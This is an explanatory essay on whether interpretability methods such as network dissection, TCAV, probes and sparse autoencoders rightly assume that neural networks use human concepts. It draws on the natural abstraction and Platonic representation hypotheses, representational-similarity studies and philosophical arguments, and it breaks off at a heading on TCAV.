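# Interpretability methods that assume neural networks use human-nameable concepts

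## What does it mean to assume that a network uses human concepts?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a very large number of multiplications and additions. Engineers choose the program's layout and a training procedure, which uses examples to set the numbers inside the program, called weights. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover those rules.

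Interpretability researchers mostly explain networks in terms that people already have, saying for example that one part detects wheels or that another tracks whether a review is favourable. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that most research in the field concentrates on concepts that humans readily understand, and that concepts without a neat human counterpart remain underexplored. Explaining a network in familiar terms assumes that it categorises things at least partly as people do. How risky this is depends on exactly what one assumes, and a small example helps to distinguish the possibilities.

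### A small bird classifier

Suppose a network classifies photographs as "bird" or "not a bird". Each of its layers computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The list a layer computes for a photograph is that layer's activation for the photograph. Each number in the list is a unit, which some papers call a neuron or a channel. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, but suppose one layer in this network has only three, called A, B and C. The later layers don't use C, and they classify the photograph as "bird" whenever A + B is greater than 6.

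| Photograph | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, beak visible | 4 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Thorn bush | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Pair of pliers | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Empty sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A direction assigns a weight to each unit, and its value is the weighted sum of the units' activations. With weights of 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, the direction's value for the heron is 1×4 + 1×4 + 0×3 = 8. In general, for weights φ and an activation h, the value is φ·h = φ₁h₁ + φ₂h₂ + … . A single unit is the direction with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on all the others.

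An intervention is a change a researcher makes to these internal numbers to test whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. Setting A to 0 for the heron lowers the sum from 8 to 4, so the answer becomes "not a bird". Setting C to 0 does not change the output. A researcher can also move the numbers along the whole direction. Subtracting 2 from both A and B again changes the heron's answer to "not a bird".

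### What counts as a concept

Philosophers have never agreed on what concepts are. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023), a review of the evidence on what networks learn, focuses instead on what concepts do. Concepts classify things, as the concept of a metro applies to the systems in Munich and London but not to most other things. Concepts also let people perform tasks. A child has the concept of addition if she can solve moderately difficult sums she has never seen before, and she may have it only partly if she can add positive numbers but not negative ones.

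A concept, then, is a reusable way of sorting cases that also helps solve a task. "Photographs whose file size is an odd number" sorts every photograph perfectly but doesn't help with any task, so it doesn't qualify. A concept need not have a name, and Barez and colleagues agree. They define a concept as a distinct unit of information that one can identify again in other contexts, and they leave open whether people can describe it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a study of the chess program AlphaZero, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) add that a concept, as a useful unit of knowledge, should leave out anything irrelevant. Their example is a beak, which anyone who grasps the concept can use to identify birds.

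Freiesleben defines a human concept as one that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively. The set of human concepts changes over time. Nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago, and people 100,000 years ago probably had rich ideas about hunting that nobody now understands. A machine-specific concept is one that a network uses and no human yet holds. This definition leaves open whether a human could learn it.

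Freiesleben sets two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part has to be active when the input contains an instance of the concept, and removing or altering the part has to remove or alter the concept's role in the prediction. Unit C shows why the first condition is not enough. It is the cleanest beak detector in the layer, but the network does not use it. A researcher who checked only which unit's activation rises with beaks would pick C and be wrong about how the classifier works. Checking only the second condition can also mislead. Suppose a fourth unit has an activation of 3 for every photograph, and the later layers need it to produce any answer. Deleting it would wreck the recognition of birds, even though its activation does not distinguish one photograph from another.

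Read literally, the two conditions are still rather permissive, because neither requires the part's activation to stay low for other things. Unit A goes up for the heron, and the network no longer recognizes the heron as a bird when A is deleted, so A counts as a representation of beaks even though it is higher for a thorn bush. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses a slightly stricter list, taken from Jacqueline Harding. The activation must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the activation to misrepresent the property. We can test for misrepresentation in the bird classifier by copying the heron's values for A and B into the run on the empty sky. The sum becomes 8 and the network answers "bird", which is the error we would expect if those two values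 together represented a beak.

### Three claims inside one assumption

"The network uses the concept of a beak" can mean three things, each stronger than the one before.

The weakest assumption is possession, meaning that the network has the concept somewhere, in some form. Correct answers are not enough to establish even this. Freiesleben points out that a network could tell sweaters from shoes by features that define the two classes, by other cues that people use, by reliable cues that people do not use, or by accidents of the dataset. If every bird in the training photographs was in flight, for example, a classifier could do very well by detecting the blue background, without representing beaks at all. Another classifier might use the fine texture of plumage, which is a reliable cue and not a mistake to use, though people don't identify birds that way.

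Location is the claim that the network represents the concept in the place the method examines. The classifier in the table responds to beaks and acts on that response, but a search through its units one at a time misses the concept. The thorn bush ranks first among the photographs on unit A, and the pliers rank first on unit B. Of the quantities the network uses, only the sum of A and B ranks the heron first. Researchers have found many units like these, which respond to unrelated things, and call them polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store far more concepts than they have units, so concepts must share units. Freiesleben reviewed the evidence that single units represent human concepts, including a well-known attempt to match units to labelled regions of images, and judged it very weak.

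Much of the field has since moved from units to directions, but the idea that concepts lie along directions is also an assumption. Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others, and they list published counterexamples. Schut and colleagues, who searched AlphaZero for such directions, call it a strong assumption with a surprising amount of evidence behind it, and they accept that they may have missed concepts that take another form.

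The strongest claim is that the human word captures everything this part of the network does. On the four photographs in the table, "beak" is a perfect name for A + B. But if the two responses add, a photograph of the pliers lying in the thorn bush gives a sum of 10, and the network classifies it as "bird". The name gives a wrong prediction here, even though the network has something like the concept and the researcher has looked in the right place.

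Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a language model that correlated reasonably well with the sentiment of a text, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think the label seems decent at first glance but is probably wrong in systematic ways that nobody has worked out, which is one reason they would rather coin a new word for it. A name can also be broader than what the part of the network represents. Researchers have found a direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the direction is all there is to how the model represents refusal.

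### Human concepts and machine concepts

In a 2022 keynote at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Google DeepMind interpretability researcher Been Kim drew two overlapping circles, one for what humans have representations for (H) and one for what machines have representations for (M). Some things lie in both circles (M∩H), some only in the human one (H−M), and some only in the machine one (M−H). According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), her example for M−H was move 37, a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol and that commentators found very strange. Kim wanted the overlap to grow. In the talk's abstract, ICLR's *Beyond interpretability*, she described the ultimate goal as a language that would let people learn from AI.

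Schut and colleagues, including Kim, later complained that interpretability had tried to "shoehorn" all of M into the overlap, with limited success. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, counts several of her own methods among the failures. Her main example is the saliency map, a picture that marks the pixels on which a prediction supposedly depends. She and her colleagues scrambled the weights of a trained network, which made its predictions meaningless, but the maps were virtually indistinguishable from the originals. This is strong evidence against those maps but much weaker evidence about concepts, because a map of pixels can fail for reasons unrelated to M−H. Kim also blames the lack of a clear, measurable goal.

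The two circles don't specify whose concepts H contains. Under Freiesleben's definition, a concept belongs to H if at least one person anywhere has it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead define H as the concepts of the human interpreter, so an ornithologist's concept can fall outside H when a programmer is inspecting the classifier. Kim gives the example of the Korean word *jeong*, an attachment that grows slowly and sits somewhere between liking and love. Koreans have the concept, but an English speaker would need a good deal of Korean culture explained before having it too. The overlap between the circles is also in doubt, since Hewitt and colleagues expect that concepts that seem to lie in M∩H would turn out, on careful inspection, to differ between humans and machines.

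M−H also lumps together four quite different situations.

Some concepts are missing from H only because nobody can put them into words. An experienced birdwatcher may tell two kinds of warbler apart without knowing how she does it. If a network sorts warblers by the same cue, the concept is not machine-specific, because a human already has it. Whether it belongs in M−H depends on how strictly one takes the requirement that people can communicate about it, since the birdwatcher could still teach it by pointing.

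Other concepts are new to everyone, but people can learn them. Schut and colleagues gave four chess grandmasters examples of concepts from AlphaZero, and all four then got better at finding the program's moves in new positions. Hewitt and colleagues connect this with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. On that view, whether a concept is learnable depends on the learner, so a club player may be unable to learn what a world champion can pick up from a few positions.

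A third group consists of concepts that people can state only at great length. Kim suspects this of move 37, which players can perhaps explain afterward in "pages of details" without being able to apply the idea to other games. The network's own computation is the extreme case. Researchers can specify it exactly, but as Hewitt and colleagues observe, nobody regards that as understanding the network. Suppose someone wrote forty pages of conditions on plumage texture that reproduced the classifier's answers. A reader could check a photograph against them line by line. She would have a definition, but she could hardly use it to sort birds, and given the two roles of a concept, it is doubtful that she would hold the concept at all.

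A network may also have concepts that no human can learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts if they matter to what the network does. They also propose an opposing conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that humans can understand everything important in a network's behaviour, given enough time, concise explanations and memory aids. Its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the conjecture is true, but they think mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computation, can succeed only if some version of it is. It is hard to see what would prove a concept alien. Kim mentions that there were some chess concepts none of the experts learned. Those concepts may be beyond human reach, or a handful of example positions may have been a poor way to teach them, or the method may have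 picked out directions that weren't concepts.

### Where the human concept enters a method

Families of methods differ in when they bring the human concept in, and so in what happens to a concept that lies outside H.

The assumption can enter before the researcher examines the network, when they draw up a concept dictionary, which is a list of human concepts with labelled examples. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), developed by Kim and colleagues, works this way. To test whether stripes affect a network's prediction of "zebra", people collect striped pictures, and the researcher uses the network's activations for them to work out a "striped" direction, then tests whether the prediction is sensitive to that direction. The test may well find no sensitivity, but someone had to think of stripes before running it. Freiesleben notes that TCAV cannot discover which non-human concepts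 a network relies on, because someone would have to supply examples of them. Even for human concepts, the examples may not pin down the intended concept. If basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the "basketball" direction may actually be a direction for orange.

Researchers who use probes introduce the human concept during the search. A probe is a small model trained to predict a labelled property from a network's activations, so the labels determine which direction it finds. In the example, a probe for beaks could use unit C, since C alone separates the heron from everything else. The probe would be perfectly accurate but would reveal nothing about how the classifier reaches its answers. TCAV is similar because it also fits a simple classifier to labelled activations, but it then tests the direction's effect on the prediction.

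The third possibility is to name concepts after training. A sparse autoencoder is a model that learns, without labels, a large list of directions and rebuilds activations from a few of them at a time. A person or a language model then labels each direction, or feature, by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Such a list can include a machine-specific concept, which a dictionary of human words could not. The label can still misrepresent that concept, because whoever writes it will choose the nearest human phrase.

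Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that human theory is already involved at this stage, since anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that concepts lie along directions and that only a few are active at once. This assumption is about the form of concepts, and it would apply equally to concepts that no human holds. The field's vocabulary can reintroduce the stronger assumption that networks use human concepts. For example, Barez and colleagues define "concept" to allow for ones that humans cannot describe, but they still introduce "feature" as the word for whatever in a model corresponds to a human-interpretable concept.

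## Why expect networks to have concepts that humans hold or could learn?

People who explain networks in human terms can defend the practice by arguing either that networks and humans learn the same concepts or, more modestly, that humans could learn whatever concepts networks have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these claims the universality of learned concepts and the universality of learnable concepts (the learned thesis and the learnable thesis, for short).

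The learned thesis entails the learnable one, because any concept people already hold is one that somebody has learned. The reverse doesn't follow, because a concept can be learnable before any human has it. Grandmasters, for example, learned some of AlphaZero's chess concepts from examples. A long enough dictionary of existing human concepts can describe a network correctly if the learned thesis is true. If only the learnable thesis is true, every such dictionary will have gaps, and people will have to learn new concepts to fill them.

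Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the learned thesis about all neural systems "at sufficient scale", so the entailment holds only if human brains are among the systems that have reached that scale. Otherwise, every large network could converge on a concept that no human has or could have. Most of the published evidence compares networks with one another, so it does not rule this out.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

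John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues for a version of the learned thesis in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He starts from the claim that most of the detail in a physical system has no effect far away, so a short summary captures nearly everything that matters at a distance. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but their collisions soon scramble the details of their motion, and anyone outside the container can predict a great deal from the air's temperature and pressure.

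Wentworth then claims that very different learners will find roughly the same summaries, because the summaries depend on the system and not on who is studying it. His last premise is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. This premise has some intuitive support, because a child can learn the word "apple" from a few examples. That would be very surprising if she had to choose among every possible way of grouping things.

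Interpretability methods depend most on the premise about everyday concepts, but it is also the least secure, because which summary is useful depends on what a creature senses and tries to predict. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) cite the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's view that each organism lives in its own perceptual world. A tick's world consists of thermal gradients and a bat's of echoes.

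In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell made part of the argument precise. They call a summary natural if it meets two conditions. The bias of a coin tossed 2,000 times meets both. Once you know the bias, seeing the first thousand tosses doesn't help you predict the second thousand, and you can estimate the bias closely from either thousand alone. They prove that if two agents make the same predictions and one uses a natural summary, then any hidden variables the other uses to explain the connection between the parts of the data must contain that summary too.

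The proof requires the two agents to make the same predictions. This assumption fails for networks that predict better than people, which are also the networks where we would most expect to find machine-specific concepts.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjecture in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs, data and training goals are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and networks supposedly infer the reality that produced them.

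Their mathematical argument concerns an idealised world made up of separate events. Cameras and writers record the same events, and a network learns from the recordings which things tend to occur together. Huh and colleagues consider networks that learn by judging whether two observations came from around the same time. In the best solution to this task, the similarity between two observations equals their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

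PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose herons appear in 1% of scenes and reeds in 5%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.05% of scenes. If they appear together in 0.5%, that is 10 times as often, and the PMI, the natural log of this ratio, is about 2.3. The argument assumes that every event has exactly one photograph and one sentence, and that each photograph or sentence identifies its event. Under these assumptions, herons and reeds appear together equally often in pictures and in text, so a vision network and a language network should learn the same similarities.

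Huh and colleagues give three reasons why real networks might approach this solution. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to be able to express it. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which should keep large ones from finding needlessly complicated alternatives.

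Ayonrinde and Jaburi add an argument from the philosophy of science. Just as a scientific theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were far from the truth, a network's success on new data would be a miracle if its representations corresponded to nothing in the world. This supports the view that networks have concepts that track something real, but those concepts need not be human ones. For example, a bird classifier might use a real plumage texture that humans have no concept of.

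The assumption of one-to-one recordings is false outside the idealised world, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. They ask whether language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their best evidence that the idea works in practice comes from colour, and is one of the few pieces that involve human perception. Counting which colours occur together in photographs gives roughly the same arrangement that language models learn from text, and both resemble the arrangement that people perceive.

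### How similar are the networks?

Two networks can have different numbers of units, so researchers cannot compare their activations number by number. Instead, they calculate how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs, then check whether the two sets of similarities agree.

Huh and colleagues mostly used a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. If one network's two closest matches for a heron are a stork and a gull, and another's are a stork and a crane, they share one neighbour out of two, so the heron scores 0.5. The overall score is the average over all inputs. On 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions, with ten neighbours each, better language models agreed more with vision models, but the scores reached only 0.16. That is an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 shared neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether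 the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement.

Other measures compare the whole pattern of similarities at once. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks score higher on these measures even when their representations are unrelated. One reason is that unrelated activations look alike when there are many units and few samples. Another is that researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which caption belonged to which picture, rerunning the whole comparison each time, and counting only similarity above what shuffled data would normally produce.

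After the correction, most of the evidence for global convergence disappeared. On one standard measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On another measure, mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those inputs are.

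Koepke and colleagues doubt that even shared nearest neighbours show much similarity between networks. When an item's ten nearest neighbours come from a collection of only 1,024, two networks can agree because nothing closer is available. When the neighbours came from 15 million items instead, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections, so the drop was not just a failure of the measure. In a larger collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be another car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

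Stronger language models did not reliably close the gap. Koepke and colleagues compared 55 language models and found that the recent ones did not continue the trend Huh and colleagues had reported on reasoning benchmarks, though they partly continued it on benchmarks closer to next-word prediction. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. With captions of that length, agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models on a measure that mostly reflects broad differences, but 51–58% on a measure of the full ordering of similarities.

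Koepke and colleagues interpret this as agreement about broad categories and disagreement about detail. One of their results doesn't fit this interpretation well, because agreement within single categories reached 77–85% of the corresponding figure for vision models. Still, the evidence that networks share a detailed picture of the world is weak. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is also no consensus about what the networks are supposed to be converging to.

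### Why shared geometry is not shared concepts

Even perfect agreement on these measures would not show that two networks use the same concepts. The bird classifier with units A, B and C classifies a photograph as "bird" when A + B is greater than 6. A second network could compute exactly the same activations, but have later layers that ignore A and B and classify a photograph as "bird" when C is greater than 2. Every similarity between photographs would be the same in both networks, so any measure of geometry would give the maximum score. The networks also agree on the heron, the thorn bush, the pliers and the empty sky. But if C responds only to beaks, the first network classifies a photograph of pliers lying in a thorn bush as "bird" and the second does not.

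A concept has to help solve a task, and the geometry of one layer doesn't determine how later layers use it. Researchers could distinguish the two classifiers with an intervention but not with a similarity score.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, a related objection from the philosophy of mind. Something that responds to beaks and also to pliers in thorn bushes could represent beaks and sometimes make mistakes, or it could correctly represent "beak or pliers in a thorn bush". Correlations fit both interpretations. Even if two networks shared the whole pattern of responses, a researcher would still not know whether "beak" was the right name for it.

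Researchers' goals may also explain some of the agreement. Huh and colleagues note that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, which could make networks converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. In that case, the resemblance might not last if developers start building networks differently.

### How people and networks judge objects

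A more direct test gives people and networks the same task. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) used an odd-one-out test, in which a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the others. The researchers had 4.7 million such judgements covering 1,854 objects. They inferred the choices of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, by treating the two pictures with the most similar activations as a pair and the third as the odd one out. They sampled 20 million of these choices.

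They then looked for a small set of dimensions that would predict each set of choices. Each object gets a score of zero or more on every dimension, and most of its scores are close to zero. They found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Some looked very similar, including ones for food, technology and round things. But people relied mainly on what objects are or what they are for, while the network relied much more on how they look. Four other networks also relied more on how objects look, although this was less pronounced in CLIP, which learns from pictures with captions.

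In their 2024 preprint, Mahner and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.55 between human and network similarities. The best-matched individual dimensions reached 0.80, but even these could mislead. One network dimension seemed to represent animals, yet some animals scored low on it and cages and mesh scored high. Heat maps and specially generated pictures had seemed to confirm the names people gave to the network's dimensions. The mismatch became clear only when the researchers compared the human and network scores picture by picture. People who name parts of a network by looking at their top examples can therefore get the names wrong.

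Multimodal language models, which process both pictures and text, seem to match people more closely. Du and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of test with the same number of objects in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, and their choices yielded 66 dimensions that were easy to interpret and strongly aligned with the human ones. Xinhua (2025) reported that multimodal models matched human choices better than the other models. These models are now old, and the result concerns everyday objects, where one would expect the most overlap.

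Models that learn only from text have the opposite weakness to VGG-16. Xu, Peng and colleagues compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 concepts in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025). The models matched people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but not on sensory or motor features. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) likewise found that LLaMA3-70B, a large language model, departed from human judgements on visual dimensions. Networks seem to resemble people most in the areas their training data cover well, which is roughly what the Platonic argument predicts once its one-to-one assumption fails.

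People evidently sort objects in ways they have no single word for. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions behind human judgements of objects, including "wood-related or brown", "repetitive or spiky" and "coarse pattern or many things". A network could therefore match human concepts very well and still be hard to describe in single words.

### Will better networks move closer to us or further away?

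Hewitt and colleagues reject the idea that scale will close the gap between humans and machines, though they accept that it may have seemed to narrow as language models went from barely coherent paragraphs to good poetry and code. Learning from human writing is presumably part of the reason, since picking up the distinctions people make helps a model predict what they write. But people still cannot reason about why one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer, or about the image patterns that networks use but people cannot see. Hewitt and colleagues also expect the gap to widen once machines exceed human ability, because by definition we don't yet know how to do things beyond our ability.

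Superhuman skill doesn't prove that a network has concepts humans lack. A pocket calculator is far better than any human at long division, and it needs no concept that a schoolchild lacks. A network could likewise outperform people by applying familiar concepts faster or to more cases at once. Superhuman skill does make machine-specific concepts more likely, but researchers have to look inside a particular network to find out whether it has any.

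The Platonic hypothesis gives Hewitt and colleagues some support. It predicts that networks converge on an accurate representation of reality, and human concepts may be less accurate. The similarity score between two superhuman networks could therefore rise even as both moved further from human concepts.

### Could people learn whatever networks know?

If the learned thesis fails, interpretability has to rely on the learnable one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a version of the learnable thesis called explanatory optimism. They conjecture that humans can understand everything important in a network's behaviour or, in the weak form, most of it. Following the physicist David Deutsch, they compare minds to computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough memory and time, and perhaps some minds can similarly understand any other mind in the same "explanatory complexity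 class". Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave defining these classes to others, so nobody can yet say whether humans and large networks belong to the same one.

The comparison with computers also supports less than it seems to, because someone who worked through a network's calculations on paper would have simulated it without understanding it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore expect a good explanation to be relatively short. Its length should grow more slowly than the number of weights in the network and should not grow with the number of inputs. This is still a very loose limit. For a network with N = 10¹² weights, an explanation of N^0.5 words would be a million words long, or about ten books. An explanation of N^0.9 words also meets the condition, but it would be about 63 billion words long and take about 480 years to read at 250 words a minute without stopping.

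The strong form of explanatory optimism can accommodate that reader, since it grants people enough time and memory aids. It claims only that explanations exist, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that finding them may take a great deal of computation. An interpretability researcher needs explanations she can find and learn in practice, because a concept that takes several lifetimes to learn would be no more useful to her than one no human could learn.

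### Could a concept be beyond all translation?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a completely untranslatable set of concepts makes no sense. He ties having a conceptual scheme to having a language, so a truly alien scheme would be a language that nobody could translate into ours. Some people say that such a scheme "organises" the world differently, but Davidson replies that organising requires separate things to organise, and if its speakers sort the same things as we do, we can begin to translate. Others say that it "fits" experience in its own way, which he thinks means only that its sentences are true. The alien scheme would then be largely true but untranslatable, and Davidson denies that we understand truth in a language apart from translation.

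He treats partial failures of translation differently. To interpret someone, we have to assume they are right about most things, since otherwise we could not tell what their words meant. Disagreements make sense only against a background of shared beliefs, and even then we cannot sharply distinguish a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs.

If Davidson is right, researchers should be suspicious of the claim that a network's concepts are entirely alien, because if they were, researchers would have no grounds for saying what any of them were about. His argument does not imply that every concept has a short translation, or that anyone will find it. It is also hard to apply to a chess program, which has no sentences that it holds true. And his advice to assume agreement is risky as a research method, because a researcher who assumes that a network mostly shares her concepts will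 tend to find them. Hewitt and colleagues warn about this confirmation bias.

Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that what exists does not depend on what we can conceive. He imagines people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, but it would still be true, and one of them who suspected that some truths lay beyond their grasp would be right. Other beings might likewise understand things that we cannot. Nagel thinks we can make sense of this possibility using very general ideas, such as "there are things we cannot understand", without being able to describe any of those things.

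Interpretability offers a concrete example of Nagel's position. A researcher can intervene on a direction and show that it sorts cases reliably and that the network depends on it, without being able to say what it represents. She would then have good evidence that the network has a concept, but no evidence about which concept it is. Davidson's point still applies when she wants to test whether the direction misrepresents some property, because she can't do so until she can specify the property.

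Nagel's argument gives researchers a reason not to blame their method for every failed explanation, but it isn't evidence that any particular network has a concept humans could never learn. Real nine-year-olds grow up, and some of them learn relativity. Likewise, people may still be able to learn a concept that nobody understands today if it is taught better.

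## What can a method find when its list of concepts is fixed in advance?

Even if people could eventually learn every concept a network has, many interpretability methods look only for concepts that somebody has already listed. Two well-known examples from 2017 are network dissection, which names single units, and TCAV, which tests whether a concept the user chooses affects a prediction. Several successors from 2025 and 2026 use much longer lists or have a language model suggest the names.

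### How network dissection names a unit

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) set out to name the units of image classifiers automatically. They needed images labelled to show where each concept appears, so they merged five existing collections into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Each concept corresponds to an English word, and most labels apply to individual pixels. One pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

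The classifiers were convolutional networks, in which a unit computes a number for every position in a picture instead of one number for the whole picture. The procedure for each unit has five steps:

1. Run every Broden picture through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge the unit's map of activations to the size of the picture and mark the pixels above the threshold.
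4. For each concept, count the pixels that have both the mark and the concept's label, and divide by the number that have at least one of the two. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU), which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.
5. Give the unit the name of the concept with the highest IoU, provided that the IoU is above 0.04.

An IoU of 0.04 is a very small overlap. Suppose the pictures contain 10 million pixels, so that unit A from the bird classifier is above its threshold on 50,000 of them. Of these, 35,000 show thorns, 4,000 show beaks and the rest show nothing in particular. If 30,000 pixels in the whole collection have the label "beak", then

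IoU = 4,000 / (50,000 + 30,000 − 4,000) ≈ 0.053.

This is enough to call A a beak detector if no other concept on the list scores higher, even though 92% of the pixels it marks are not on beaks. If the list also contained "thorn", with 40,000 labelled pixels, the IoU for thorns would be 35,000 / 55,000 ≈ 0.64, and the same unit would be called a thorn detector.

The fixed threshold also limits how high a score can be. If sky covers a tenth of the pixels, a unit that is active only on sky can score at most 50,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.05. In this example, no unit can reach the cut-off for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, or less than 0.02%, however closely it tracks that concept.

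Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, counted the object detectors in the last convolutional layer of two networks that classify places. AlexNet had 81, covering 40 different objects, and the much deeper ResNet had 774, covering 84. The method therefore gave object names to about 32% of the 256 units in AlexNet's layer and 38% of the 2,048 in ResNet's.

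Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the names. Among the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of names that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to the concept list, because Broden's colours and textures could describe only a minority of the units there. They acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches a human concept that Broden doesn't include.

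### What happens when the units are mixed

A layer's units are only one way to represent the information it contains. A researcher could replace two units, A and B, with the mixtures A + B and A − B and adjust the later layers to undo the mixing, and the network would give exactly the same answers. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation, which mixes all the units in this way, to AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

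In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also retrained the later layers from scratch on the rotated units. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained it without the rotation.

This is good evidence that Broden's concepts line up with single units more often than with random directions. But after the rotation, the test missed most of the concepts it had found before, even though the layer contained the same information. A low count therefore doesn't show that a network has few human concepts. The result also depends on the network's design. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on layers without a ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, and found that single units were no easier to name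 than mixtures of units.

### Do the named units do what their names suggest?

Freiesleben is impressed by the story behind network dissection but not by its numbers. Even the best example units have an IoU of only about 30%, and Bau and colleagues don't explain why they set the cut-off at 0.04. Only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, while a single concept can match many, as with ResNet's up to 37 airplane units. Freiesleben also says that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass the cut-off, which seems too harsh given that 38% of them were labeled with an object.

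A unit can be a good sign that an object is present even when its overlap with the object is low. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) updated the method with 1,825 concepts and a network that labels the pixels automatically. One unit had an IoU of only 9% for airplanes, but its highest activation in a picture could be used to tell airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy on a different collection of pictures, where guessing would give 50%.

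Freiesleben's other objection is that a unit that matches a concept may not play that concept's role in the prediction. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, tested this by deleting units one at a time. When they deleted a unit in AlexNet that responds to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Freiesleben puts the average loss for a class at around 8%, with one extreme case of 50%. He expects deleting all 37 airplane units would make ResNet only slightly worse at detecting airplanes.

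That prediction now looks doubtful, because groups of units matter much more than single ones. In 2020, Bau and colleagues took a layer of 512 units and deleted the 20 that mattered most for one type of scene. Accuracy on that type fell to 53.0% on average (chance is 50%). Deleting the other 492 units lowered it by only 3.6 points. This doesn't quite refute Freiesleben, since the researchers chose the 20 units by importance rather than by name.

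Bau and colleagues did choose units by name in an experiment on a network that generates pictures of churches. Deleting the 20 units that best matched "tree" removed 53.3% of the tree pixels and left the buildings unchanged. This comes close to meeting Freiesleben's demand that removing a concept's units should remove its role. But it took 20 units to remove about half of the tree pixels, so the experiment is much better evidence that the network has the concept than that it keeps the concept in one unit.

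### How TCAV tests a concept

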